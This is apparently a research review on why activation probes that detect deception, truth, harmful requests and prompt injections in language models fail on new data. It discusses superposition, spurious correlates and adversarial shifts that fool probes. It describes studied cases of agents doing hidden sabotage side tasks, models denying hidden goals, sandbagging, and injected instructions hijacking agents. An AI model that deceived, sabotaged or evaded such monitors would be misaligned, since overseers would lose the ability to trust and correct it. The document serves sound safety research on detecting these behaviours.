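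Researchers had earlier worried that a probe's accuracy might mislead in a different way. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the activations or has learned the task by itself. In their main example, a probe tags each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

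A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence of what the activations contain.

Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe, but high selectivity doesn't establish that a deception probe detects deception. Suppose the probe detects role-play, and role-play matches the deception label in the data. The probe does well on the real labels and badly on random labels, which role-play doesn't predict, so its selectivity is high even though it has learned nothing about deception. For deception probes, *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

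Two papers also raise doubts about what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random tags is a rather trivial task, which a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise.

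A control task can rule out a correlate that the researcher has identified in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only thing to learn. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another.

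The same design would work for tone. One could shuffle the deception labels among answers of the same tone and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If the real probe did no better than the control, it would probably be a tone detector. If it did better, it would have to be using something besides tone, though it might also be using tone.

### A correlate that agrees with every label

Tone and position are easy to vary once someone thinks of them, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a correlate that labelled data may never separate from the truth. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears to be safe when it is gone. If the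 system predicts the misleading video correctly, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its internal state. The goal is to train a "reporter", of which a probe is a very simple example, to read this state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

People can only label cases they understand, and two different reporters would fit all of those labels. The direct translator reports what the system's internal state implies about the diamond, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Since both fit the labels, training doesn't favor the translator. If labelers sometimes make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces them. The two give different answers only when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, which is when the answer matters most.

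Better labels help only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might think of, and its answers would match all the new labels. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

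They also consider penalising complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems more complicated than looking up a fact. But they argue that looking up the fact could be even more complicated if the system represents the world in a very detailed and unfamiliar way.

A linear probe can't simulate a person, because it can only read what the language model has already computed. But the model itself may represent what people believe, since people write what they believe and the model is trained to predict their writing. If it represents both "this is true" and "people would think this is true" as directions, the two are equally simple for a linear probe, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to expect the probe to learn one rather than the other.

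The argument is about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation where it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. Still, nobody has found an easy way around the problem. *ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for solutions, and that most explored approaches it had already considered.

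### What do truth probes read?

Truth probes have a milder version of this problem. Researchers usually train them on simple factual statements that the labelers already know to be true or false, so "true", "widely believed" and "likely to appear in a text" describe almost the same statements.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, examined two methods for reading beliefs from activations, one trained with labels and the other without. In their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, they report that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways when tested on LLaMA 30B. They also argue that these methods are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs. If they are right, cleaner versions of the same training data won't be enough to fix the methods.

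*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tries to separate truth from what people believe, using falsehoods that people in some historical era believed and others that they didn't. A probe that distinguishes the two kinds of falsehood has a direction almost orthogonal to the truth probe's. This is mildly encouraging, since the truth probe was evidently not just tracking what people of that era believed. But the test can't separate truth from the beliefs of today's labellers, who know that the historical beliefs were false. According to the paper, its truth probes may also follow coherence or likelihood.

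A truth probe might also track what the model believes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests this, because its probes' scores help predict whether a model will retract a wrong answer. This would help with detecting lies, since a lie contradicts what the speaker believes, whether or not the belief is correct.

We then need examples where we know what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues use transcripts that plainly show the evidence, for example when a tool returns a result and the model then states the opposite. The labels for these transcripts don't depend on how much a person knows about the world. However, a careful reader of the transcript would also spot the falsehood, so a readout of what a reader would believe still agrees with the label.

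Their test on two fine-tuned models that both deny having a hidden goal avoids this difficulty, because the labels came from how the models were trained. The transcripts looked alike, so a probe that tracked what a reader would conclude could not have succeeded as theirs did. This is some of the best evidence that a probe need not become a human simulator.

Testing a lie detector on a fine-tuned model depends on the model believing what its training was meant to make it believe. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that models built for such tests often don't hold the intended beliefs, which makes both good and bad results for lie detectors hard to interpret. It concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

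### Different changes, different remedies

A probe that relies on non-robust features can be fooled by a small shift of the activation in the wrong direction. Such shifts are harmless to a probe that relies on a robust correlate, but it may be fooled by an ordinary change, such as a lie told in a casual tone, which could move the activation a long way. The two cases therefore need different remedies.

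The remedy for fragile features would be to train the probe to withstand small shifts in its input. This requires no new examples and no guess about which features are at fault. It does little against a spurious correlate that survives small shifts, and in the formal tone example it would favour the wrong probe.

To keep a probe from relying on a sturdy correlate, someone has to think of the correlate and then find examples that contain only the correlate or only the concept. von Klinski and colleagues added questions with system prompts that instruct the model to answer incorrectly. The false answers to these questions follow the instruction, and the models gave them more than 99% of the probability, so the probe can't rely on obedience or likelihood to identify the true answer. The probe trained on this mixture passed their tests for those correlates, but they expect that many others remain.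 Kumar and colleagues similarly recommend counterfactual examples, which break a correlation without otherwise changing the text's meaning. They add that the result depends on how varied these examples are and whether they cover every aspect of the correlate.

A defender of the first account can reply that the disagreement is only about the perturbation set. Ilyas and colleagues' definitions allow any set of changes, not just small shifts. If the set includes all rewrites of a text in another style, formal tone stops predicting the label under an allowed change, which makes it a non-robust feature. Training on counterfactual examples then looks like robust training with a different perturbation set.

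This reply is correct, and it is useful if the researcher fixes the set in advance. An experiment can then refute a claim such as "this probe will fail when we rewrite its inputs in another style." The wider account also still predicts that robustness reduces accuracy, since a probe that stops using tone will do worse wherever tone is informative.

But much of the original explanation no longer applies. It describes many faint signals, each easy to reverse, that add up to a nearly perfect probe, which doesn't fit a single strong correlate. Goh's formula doesn't hold either, because a change of style doesn't move activations equally far in every direction, and we would have to measure where it moves them. And if we enlarge the perturbation set after each failure to include whatever caused it, every failure comes from non-robust features by definition, so the account no longer predicts anything.

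A wider set also requires someone to judge which changes preserve the concept. This is easy for style, since a lie in casual language is still a lie. To expose a human simulator, the set would have to include changes that make people's beliefs wrong without changing the facts. People can construct some of these changes, as the operator of the vault does, but not those that no person would understand.

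## The view that the fault lies in how models store concepts

Better examples can help a probe only if the activations contain a direction that tracks deception and little else. A probe fitted without error to varied, well-labelled data could still fail if the model has no single, stable direction for deception. The direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, the model may use different directions for different kinds of deception, or further training may move the direction after the probe is fitted.

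### Three features in two dimensions

Many researchers think that a model stores each feature as a direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If these directions had to be at right angles to one another, a layer could store only as many features as it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, so they rarely interfere with each other.

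When their networks store three equally important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is a triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose the features are deception, legal language and French:

- deception: v₁ = (1, 0)
- legal language: v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- French: v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

A probe that reads along v₁ gives the score a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the three features. If at most one feature is present at a time, a text with deception scores 1, a text with either of the others scores −0.5, and a text with none scores 0, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies every text correctly.

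Adding either legal language or French at strength 0.6 to a deceptive answer lowers the score to 0.7. Adding both at that strength lowers it to 0.4, and the probe misses the lie. When all three features are at full strength, their directions sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. No probe of any kind could use that activation to tell the two texts apart.

The probe in this example is as faithful as a linear probe can be, because it reads along the model's own direction for deception. It still fails, so faithfulness doesn't guarantee robustness.

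In a large model each overlap is smaller, but there are many more of them. The score for feature j is its own strength plus an interference term:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all other features i.

If 400 other features each have an overlap of −0.05 with deception, raising each of them by 0.1 lowers the score by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, twice what deception at strength 1 contributes. Ordinary text seldom activates so many of these features together, but an adversary can search for an input that does.

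Overlap gives an adversary another way to shift the activation, which is to leave the deception as it is and change many things unrelated to it. Overlap doesn't make a linear probe more sensitive to a given shift, since Goh's formula has no term for it.

### Does overlap cause vulnerability?

Elhage and colleagues tested this on toy networks that compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They limited the attacker to changes no larger than 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

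Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment and tested for causation in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

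To test the reverse direction, they trained new networks on a loss that weighted ordinary and attacked inputs equally. At the same level of sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined most closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often harder to fool than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

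Nobody knows how to set the level of superposition in a realistic network, so for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could only test whether robust training reduces it. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of versions trained against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which they read as a sign of less superposition. They say they can't think of another explanation, but the robust networks' activations might vary along fewer dimensions, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

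They also found that a strong, multi-step attack increased the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of the ordinary pipeline by a factor of 2.8, as one would expect if attacks disturb many features at once. A weaker, one-step attack increased the number by only 2%. However, the strong attack might have produced activations unlike any the autoencoder was trained on, which could inflate the count.

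Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a setting that is closer to probes. The last layer of a classifier computes one weighted sum of the activation for each class, so it is in effect a set of linear probes, although they are trained together with the rest of the network. In a small synthetic network, the overlaps between the classes' weight vectors determine the best possible attack, so it can be calculated in advance. Attacks found by a standard search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means the same direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

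They then put a narrow layer just before the output of image classifiers. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", roughly as expected from the overlaps. With ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the other scores was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because in two dimensions almost any shift from "truck" towards "car" has to move the other scores in much this way. The two-dimensional classifier was also right only 58.7% of the time, against 89.3% with ten dimensions.

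The same pattern appeared without a narrow layer. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This makes the ResNet18 result harder to interpret, because using fewer dimensions was associated with more interference here but could also make an autoencoder's task easier.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it, which seems about right for the toy networks. None of these experiments used a language model or a probe fitted after training, so applying the conclusion to deception probes is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since language models surely have many more features than dimensions.

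### Interference need not predict the label

Superposition and non-robust features can have very similar observable effects. On both accounts, many faint contributions add up to a large change in the score, and an attack on one model can work on another. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred between their synthetic networks 5% of the time when the features were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data pushed every network towards the same arrangement of features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images in the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues may activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. So neither transfer nor that experiment can show which account is right.

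The accounts differ on whether the exploited features must help predict the label. Non-robust features are useful for predicting it by definition, but legal language and French could be equally common in honest and deceptive answers and still fool the probe in the triangle. Stevinson and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of how features are stored. The same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to those the decision depends on, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

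To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could take the features that a successful attack changes and measure how well each one predicts the label in the probe's training data. If they predict it well, the attack exploited non-robust features. If most of them are unrelated to the label, interference is the better explanation.

The remedy is also different, since the training set would need more variety. A feature that varies in the training data but doesn't predict the label is noise to the probe, and training will turn the probe away from it where possible. But if every training example is in English, training won't reduce the probe's overlap with a feature for French. Balancing the data removes a correlate such as tone, but doesn't help with a feature that never appears in the data.

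### Several kinds of deception

A model might also represent a lie to a customer, a concealed side task and a deliberately bad exam answer along quite different directions. Suppose there are four such kinds of behavior with orthogonal directions, and each shifts the activation by four standard deviations of the noise. A probe for one kind detects about 95% of its cases at a 1% false positive rate. A single linear probe that treats all four equally has to point between their directions, so it measures each shift at half strength and its recall falls to 37%. Four separate probes with stricter thresholds, where any one can trigger the alarm, would detect about 88% at the same overall false positive rate.

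Earlier work, including that of Natarajan and colleagues, has found signs that different forms of deception have different directions. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite it as a reason to want larger probes and richer data. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), combines 28 families of transcripts, and they trained four designs of probe on it:

- The linear design fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, reads one token near the end of the transcript, and averages the scores.
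- The second design reads the same token and layers, but replaces each linear probe with a small neural network.
- The covariance design reads every token of the last user message and reply, at all six layers together, and uses both the average activation and how its components vary together.
- The axial design is a small transformer that reads those same tokens and layers.

In the sabotage tests, the researchers gave an agent an ordinary job, such as repaying a user's friends after a trip, and in half of the episodes they also gave it a hidden side task. After each step, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" with the answer "No" or "Yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two answers. A good probe should react to "No" when that answer is false.

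The table compares AUROC on held-out FIBS data with recall on the sabotage steps at a 1% false positive rate for two of the agents, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. The held-out AUROC was measured while choosing the training settings. For the first two designs, the held-out AUROCs are averages over the six single-layer probes.

| Probe design | Kimi K3, held-out FIBS | Kimi K3, sabotage | Nemotron-3 Ultra, held-out FIBS | Nemotron-3 Ultra, sabotage |
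|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.92 | 16.4% | 0.97 | 45.6% |
| Small neural network | 0.92 | 30.5% | 0.98 | 39.2% |
| Covariance | above 0.99 | 64.5% | above 0.99 | 29.1% |
| Axial | above 0.99 | 61.2% | above 0.99 | 29.9% |

The two probe designs that read more of the activations are clearly better than the linear design on data like their training set. On sabotage, they catch about four times as many steps as the linear design on Kimi K3, but fewer on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The larger probes seem to have learned something peculiar to FIBS in the Nemotron case, which would come from the training data and not from how the model stores concepts.

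Even the result for Kimi K3 is weak evidence that a concept is stored along several directions. The larger designs have more capacity, but they also read more tokens, so they may be using a signal that isn't present at the single token the linear probe reads. Comparing the linear design with the small neural network is cleaner because both read the same activations. The network does better on one model and worse on the other.

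Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. In one test, they kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it towards another answer. The covariance and axial designs consistently beat the other two at detecting whether the final answer matched the model's original belief. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four designs, including the linear one, reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

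Results on fine-tuned models that deny a hidden goal were more mixed. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. Its median was 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial gave a median of 0.913, so the probe added little here.

One of those eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider when its system prompt said the user was a business customer, and behaved normally for users on the free tier. It denied having this goal in both cases. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not believe that it has the goal, in which case there was no lie to detect. The experiment can't rule out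 that the model represents the falsehood elsewhere.

Some of the study's results count against a strong version of this view, in which every kind of deception has its own direction. If that were true, a probe should need examples of many kinds. But with about 39,000 training examples, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC on sabotage by at most 0.005. With 6,000 examples, the clear gains over a single family were only 0.016 to 0.049. The appended question may explain this, since it turns every kind of sabotage into the same act, a false answer about the model's own conduct. One direction may be enough for that, even if deception that nobody asks about is more varied.

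### Directions that move

Even a good probe direction may change when the model is fine-tuned. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate all the activations in a layer such as the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. So a model's behaviour doesn't determine the direction of any concept. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and doesn't particularly favour rotating everything, but it also isn't constrained to preserve the direction that an external probe uses.

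Superposition gives a more specific reason for directions to move. In one toy network, five equally common features formed a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the other four formed a square and the rare feature no longer had a direction. If large models behave like this, fine-tuning on legal documents, for example, could move the direction for deception even if none of the documents involved deception. But Elhage and colleagues warn that such tidy geometry may be partly specific to the toy model.

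Duan found that new probes recover most of the performance that old ones lose after fine-tuning, which fits this view. Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded on fine-tuned models, but this doesn't contradict the view, because they trained a separate probe for each model with a hidden goal.

### What robust training could gain

Robust training of a linear probe changes only the probe's weights, so it can help only to a limited extent if the fault is in the activations.

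In the triangle, any probe that responds to deception must also respond to at least one of the other features, because the three directions sum to zero. We can turn the probe until it ignores legal language, which gives the score 0.87a₁ − 0.87a₃, but French then affects the score as much as deception does, where before it had half the effect. Higher dimensions give the probe more freedom to avoid overlaps, but there are still more features than dimensions. Training against all shifts up to length ε doesn't steer the probe away from overlaps either, because the penalty depends on the length of w and not on which features w responds to. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks did lose superposition under robust training, but that training changed the networks themselves, while training a probe leaves the model unchanged.

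Even with several kinds of deception, robust training still produces a probe with only one direction. In the example with four kinds, the shared probe can withstand shifts only half as large as a dedicated probe can. Training may turn the probe's direction towards some kinds, making it more robust for those and less robust for the rest. We should therefore expect uneven gains, largest for the kinds that are common in the training data or strongly represented, and an average score could easily hide the losses.

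If a model update moves a concept's direction, training the probe against shifts of up to ε protects it only if the update moves the activations by less than ε. Rotating an activation by just 10 degrees moves it by about 17% of its length. A larger ε would cover more updates but probably reduce the probe's accuracy, and refitting the probe on the updated model would help more.

All three versions of this view allow robust training to help a little, for instance by removing weight that the probe had put on noise. They would be hard to defend if robust training alone, with the model frozen, made a linear probe transfer much better to new kinds of deception and stay accurate when unrelated features change. That would suggest that the activations already contained a good direction and that ordinary training had failed to find it.

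## What failing probes respond to

Under all three views, a probe can pass its tests and then fail on new data, so the failure alone doesn't show which view is right. Researchers learn more by changing one property of the input at a time. For example, they can replace a harmful request with a harmless one that has similar wording, to see whether the probe's score depends on the harm or the wording.

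### Harmful requests with the harm removed

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Each probe was a support vector machine, a max-margin classifier, that read the model's last-layer activation at the last token of the request. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same two collections.

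The probes were much less accurate on new collections. After training on ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either of two other datasets, they caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. A badly placed threshold probably isn't the whole explanation, because one probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless requests in another new collection but only 1.2% of the AdvBench requests and none of the HarmBench ones. The probes may have learned to tell questions from commands, since the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. Wang and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

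The main test used "cleaned" requests. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request by replacing the dangerous words with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Since a cleaned request is harmless, the probe should label it "benign", and accuracy is the share of cleaned requests that it labels this way.

On Gemma-3-4B, a probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench was 99.0% accurate on the original data but 24.4% accurate on the cleaned requests, which no longer contained any harm. It flagged about 76% of them as harmful. Across three models, four harmful datasets and two ordinary ones, accuracy on cleaned requests ranged from 8.0% to 37.0%.

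Most of these false alarms seem to come from phrasing. When GPT-4o reworded cleaned requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, changing the sentence structure but not the harmless meaning, the probes' accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Vocabulary probably matters too, since the probes flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python process".

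The rewording test has two weaknesses. First, cleaning can produce very odd text (the instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes"), so rewording may have helped partly by making the text more natural. Second, Wang and colleagues reworded only the cleaned requests, not the harmful originals. If the probes had still flagged reworded harmful requests, they would have been responding to harm as well as phrasing. So the experiment shows that the phrasing is enough to trigger the probes, but not that they ignore harm.

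Still, the result fits the view that probes learn accidental patterns in their training data. Nearly every training example phrased like an AdvBench request was harmful, so training did little to make the probe distinguish the phrasing from the harm. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the same kind of data, so surface cues were enough to solve the training task.

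When asked whether a request was malicious, three of the models correctly classified 96.5 to 99.8% of the harmful requests and at least 99.8% of the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. This may be right, but they don't report how the models judged the cleaned requests. Asking the question could also make a model compute something it wouldn't otherwise compute. If so, a probe applied to the request alone would have less to detect.

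*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) somewhat supports this last possibility. It adds an instruction to classify the input before the probe reads the activations, and finds that probes then transfer better. The gain remains when the instruction contains no attack vocabulary, so trigger words in the instruction can't explain it. The paper does not claim that the improved probes detect harmfulness itself.

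### Changing only the training data

If the training data are at fault, better data should fix the probe without any change to the model. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, using six open models acting as agents that read emails, files and other content. Their probes are meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in such content to make the agent obey the attacker instead of its user.

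Probes are usually trained to distinguish moments when the agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. These moments also differ in their position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

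They then built harmless cases that share these correlates. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They added both kinds to the training data, along with attacks written as plain text and other moments from clean conversations. The table gives medians over the six models for new tasks in applications from the training data.

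| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | AUROC, attack against clean twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 0.87 |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, added data | 17% | 11% | 0.98 |

The middle row shows that a different way of fitting the probe helps with the twins but hardly at all with the look-alikes. Kale and Vishwanath also tried the additions one at a time, and each mainly reduced the errors it was designed to fix. Adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12% and on twins from 57% to 37%.

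This is stronger evidence for the training-data view than the cleaned requests provide, because here the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failure shrank. It also counts against the view that the activations cause the failure, at least for this concept, because they already contained a usable direction.

But the repair is incomplete. In applications that were not in the training data, the new probe still raised few false alarms but flagged only 58% of the plain-text attacks at its default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe. In applications that were in the training data, it flagged 33% of harmless instructions addressed to human readers, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, while the standard probe flagged 90%. This improvement is real, since no probe had trained on such instructions, but 33% is a high false-alarm rate for text that is common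 in office email.

### Intent, prompt or disobedience

Phrasing is an obvious possible cause of failure when a probe reads a user's request. It is less obvious for deception probes trained on paired instructions, because the conversations researchers later use to test them don't contain those instructions.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that these probes capture an intent to deceive. Their main evidence is that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC between probes, while the facts in the model's replies accounted for very little. They reason that the instruction sets the intent and the facts supply only content, so the probes must be tracking intent.

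The small share for the facts is weaker evidence than it looks. Every fact appears with both instructions, so it contributes largely the same thing to the activation under both labels and does little to help a probe separate them. We would expect a small share whether the probes had learned intent or only some trace of the instruction's wording.

A second experiment gives their reading better support. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, forgery and hoaxes, and trained a probe on each type. They then tested the probes on invented scenarios of each type, worded differently from the training instructions. The probe for the matching type beat the general-purpose one in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the best three in 8, where chance would give about 3. A probe that had learned only the exact words of its instructions couldn't do this, so the result counts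 against the view that probes respond only to surface cues. However, the scenarios also told the model to behave deceptively, so a probe could succeed by recognising that kind of instruction.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on honest and deceptive instructions in the Gemma 3 family of models. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. The probe scored these correct answers as deceptive about as reliably as it did the actual lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively on the 27-billion-parameter model. So the probe responds to the deceptive prompt, or to an intent that the prompt creates, rather than to the lie itself. Kumar points out that the result fits both explanations.

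Von Klinski and colleagues tested another possibility, that probes respond to disobedience. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually also breaks an instruction. To separate the two, the team wrote questions where the correct answer is the disobedient one. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is incorrect but follows the formatting instruction.

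On these questions in Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.170 at ranking correct answers as more honest than incorrect ones. It usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more honest. Their probe trained on role-play scored 0.393, also worse than guessing. Both probes also scored lower when true and false answers shared a persona prompt. The instruction-pair probe fell from 0.862 on the original data to 0.438, and the role-play probe from 0.941 to 0.819.

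Natarajan and colleagues describe a case that looks like the same mistake. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson and is told to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or playing down information. When it admits a damaging fact, the general-purpose probe flags the admission as deceptive, while a probe trained with instructions about overt lies correctly scores it as honest. The researchers suggest that the general-purpose probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

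These probes seem to respond to something more abstract than vocabulary but different from deception. That favours the more defensible version of the training-data view. To follow its instructions, a model has to represent what they require, and the paired instructions make that representation correlate with the label.

Failing probes may also respond to other correlates of this kind. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On one model, it was almost perfect on the tests for obedience, likelihood and the persona's beliefs. But its AUROC was only 0.171 when true and false answers appeared under the same persona prompt, and none of the three correlates explains why.

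Some of the evidence in this group also favours the view that deception has several directions. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe raised the mean AUROC on ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they chose each probe by its result on the same dataset. But the directions can't be entirely unrelated. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception work almost perfectly on instructed deception, but that transfer in the other direction is weaker. This suggests that the two kinds of deception share a component, and that probes trained on instructed deception also pick up something specific to instructions.

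### A better direction in the same activations

When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, the activations might contain no direction that works on both the old data and the new. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such a direction. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 on a trading agent's reports about its use of insider information and 0.606 on sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. On the third dataset, in which the trader denies insider trading when questioned, its AUROC was already 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

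Yoo and Skapars first checked whether the information needed to detect deception was available. They computed the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then trained new probes within that space on each of the three target datasets. These probes reached AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950, so the space contained enough information to detect deception in every dataset.

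Next they searched for a subset of components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. Starting with no components, they tried adding each remaining one in turn, training a probe on the role-play data with only that component and those already chosen. At each step they kept the addition that most improved AUROC on the target, and they stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. The final subsets averaged 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging.

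The researchers trained the probe's weights only on the role-play labels, but they used the target labels to choose which components the probe could use. To limit overfitting, they chose the components on four fifths of the target data and tested the probe on the remaining fifth. They call the result an upper bound on transfer, since nobody would have target labels for a truly new kind of deception.

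A second method used no target data. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component and had it describe the contrast and rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
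|---|---|---|
| No restriction (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen from the language model's descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen by search, using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible gain on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging. A control probe trained on the 19 components with the greatest variance did much worse on both datasets, so using fewer components is not enough unless they are well chosen.

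The original probe relied most on components that did not transfer. When the researchers kept only the components with the largest weights, the probe transferred about as poorly as before. Of the 15 highest-weighted components they list, only one appears in the set the search selected for insider-trading reports, and only one in the set for sandbagging.

This is good evidence that ordinary training had produced a poor direction when a better one was available in the same activations. It favours the training-data view over the claim that the model has no usable direction. But the search selected a different set for each target, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction detects all three kinds of deception.

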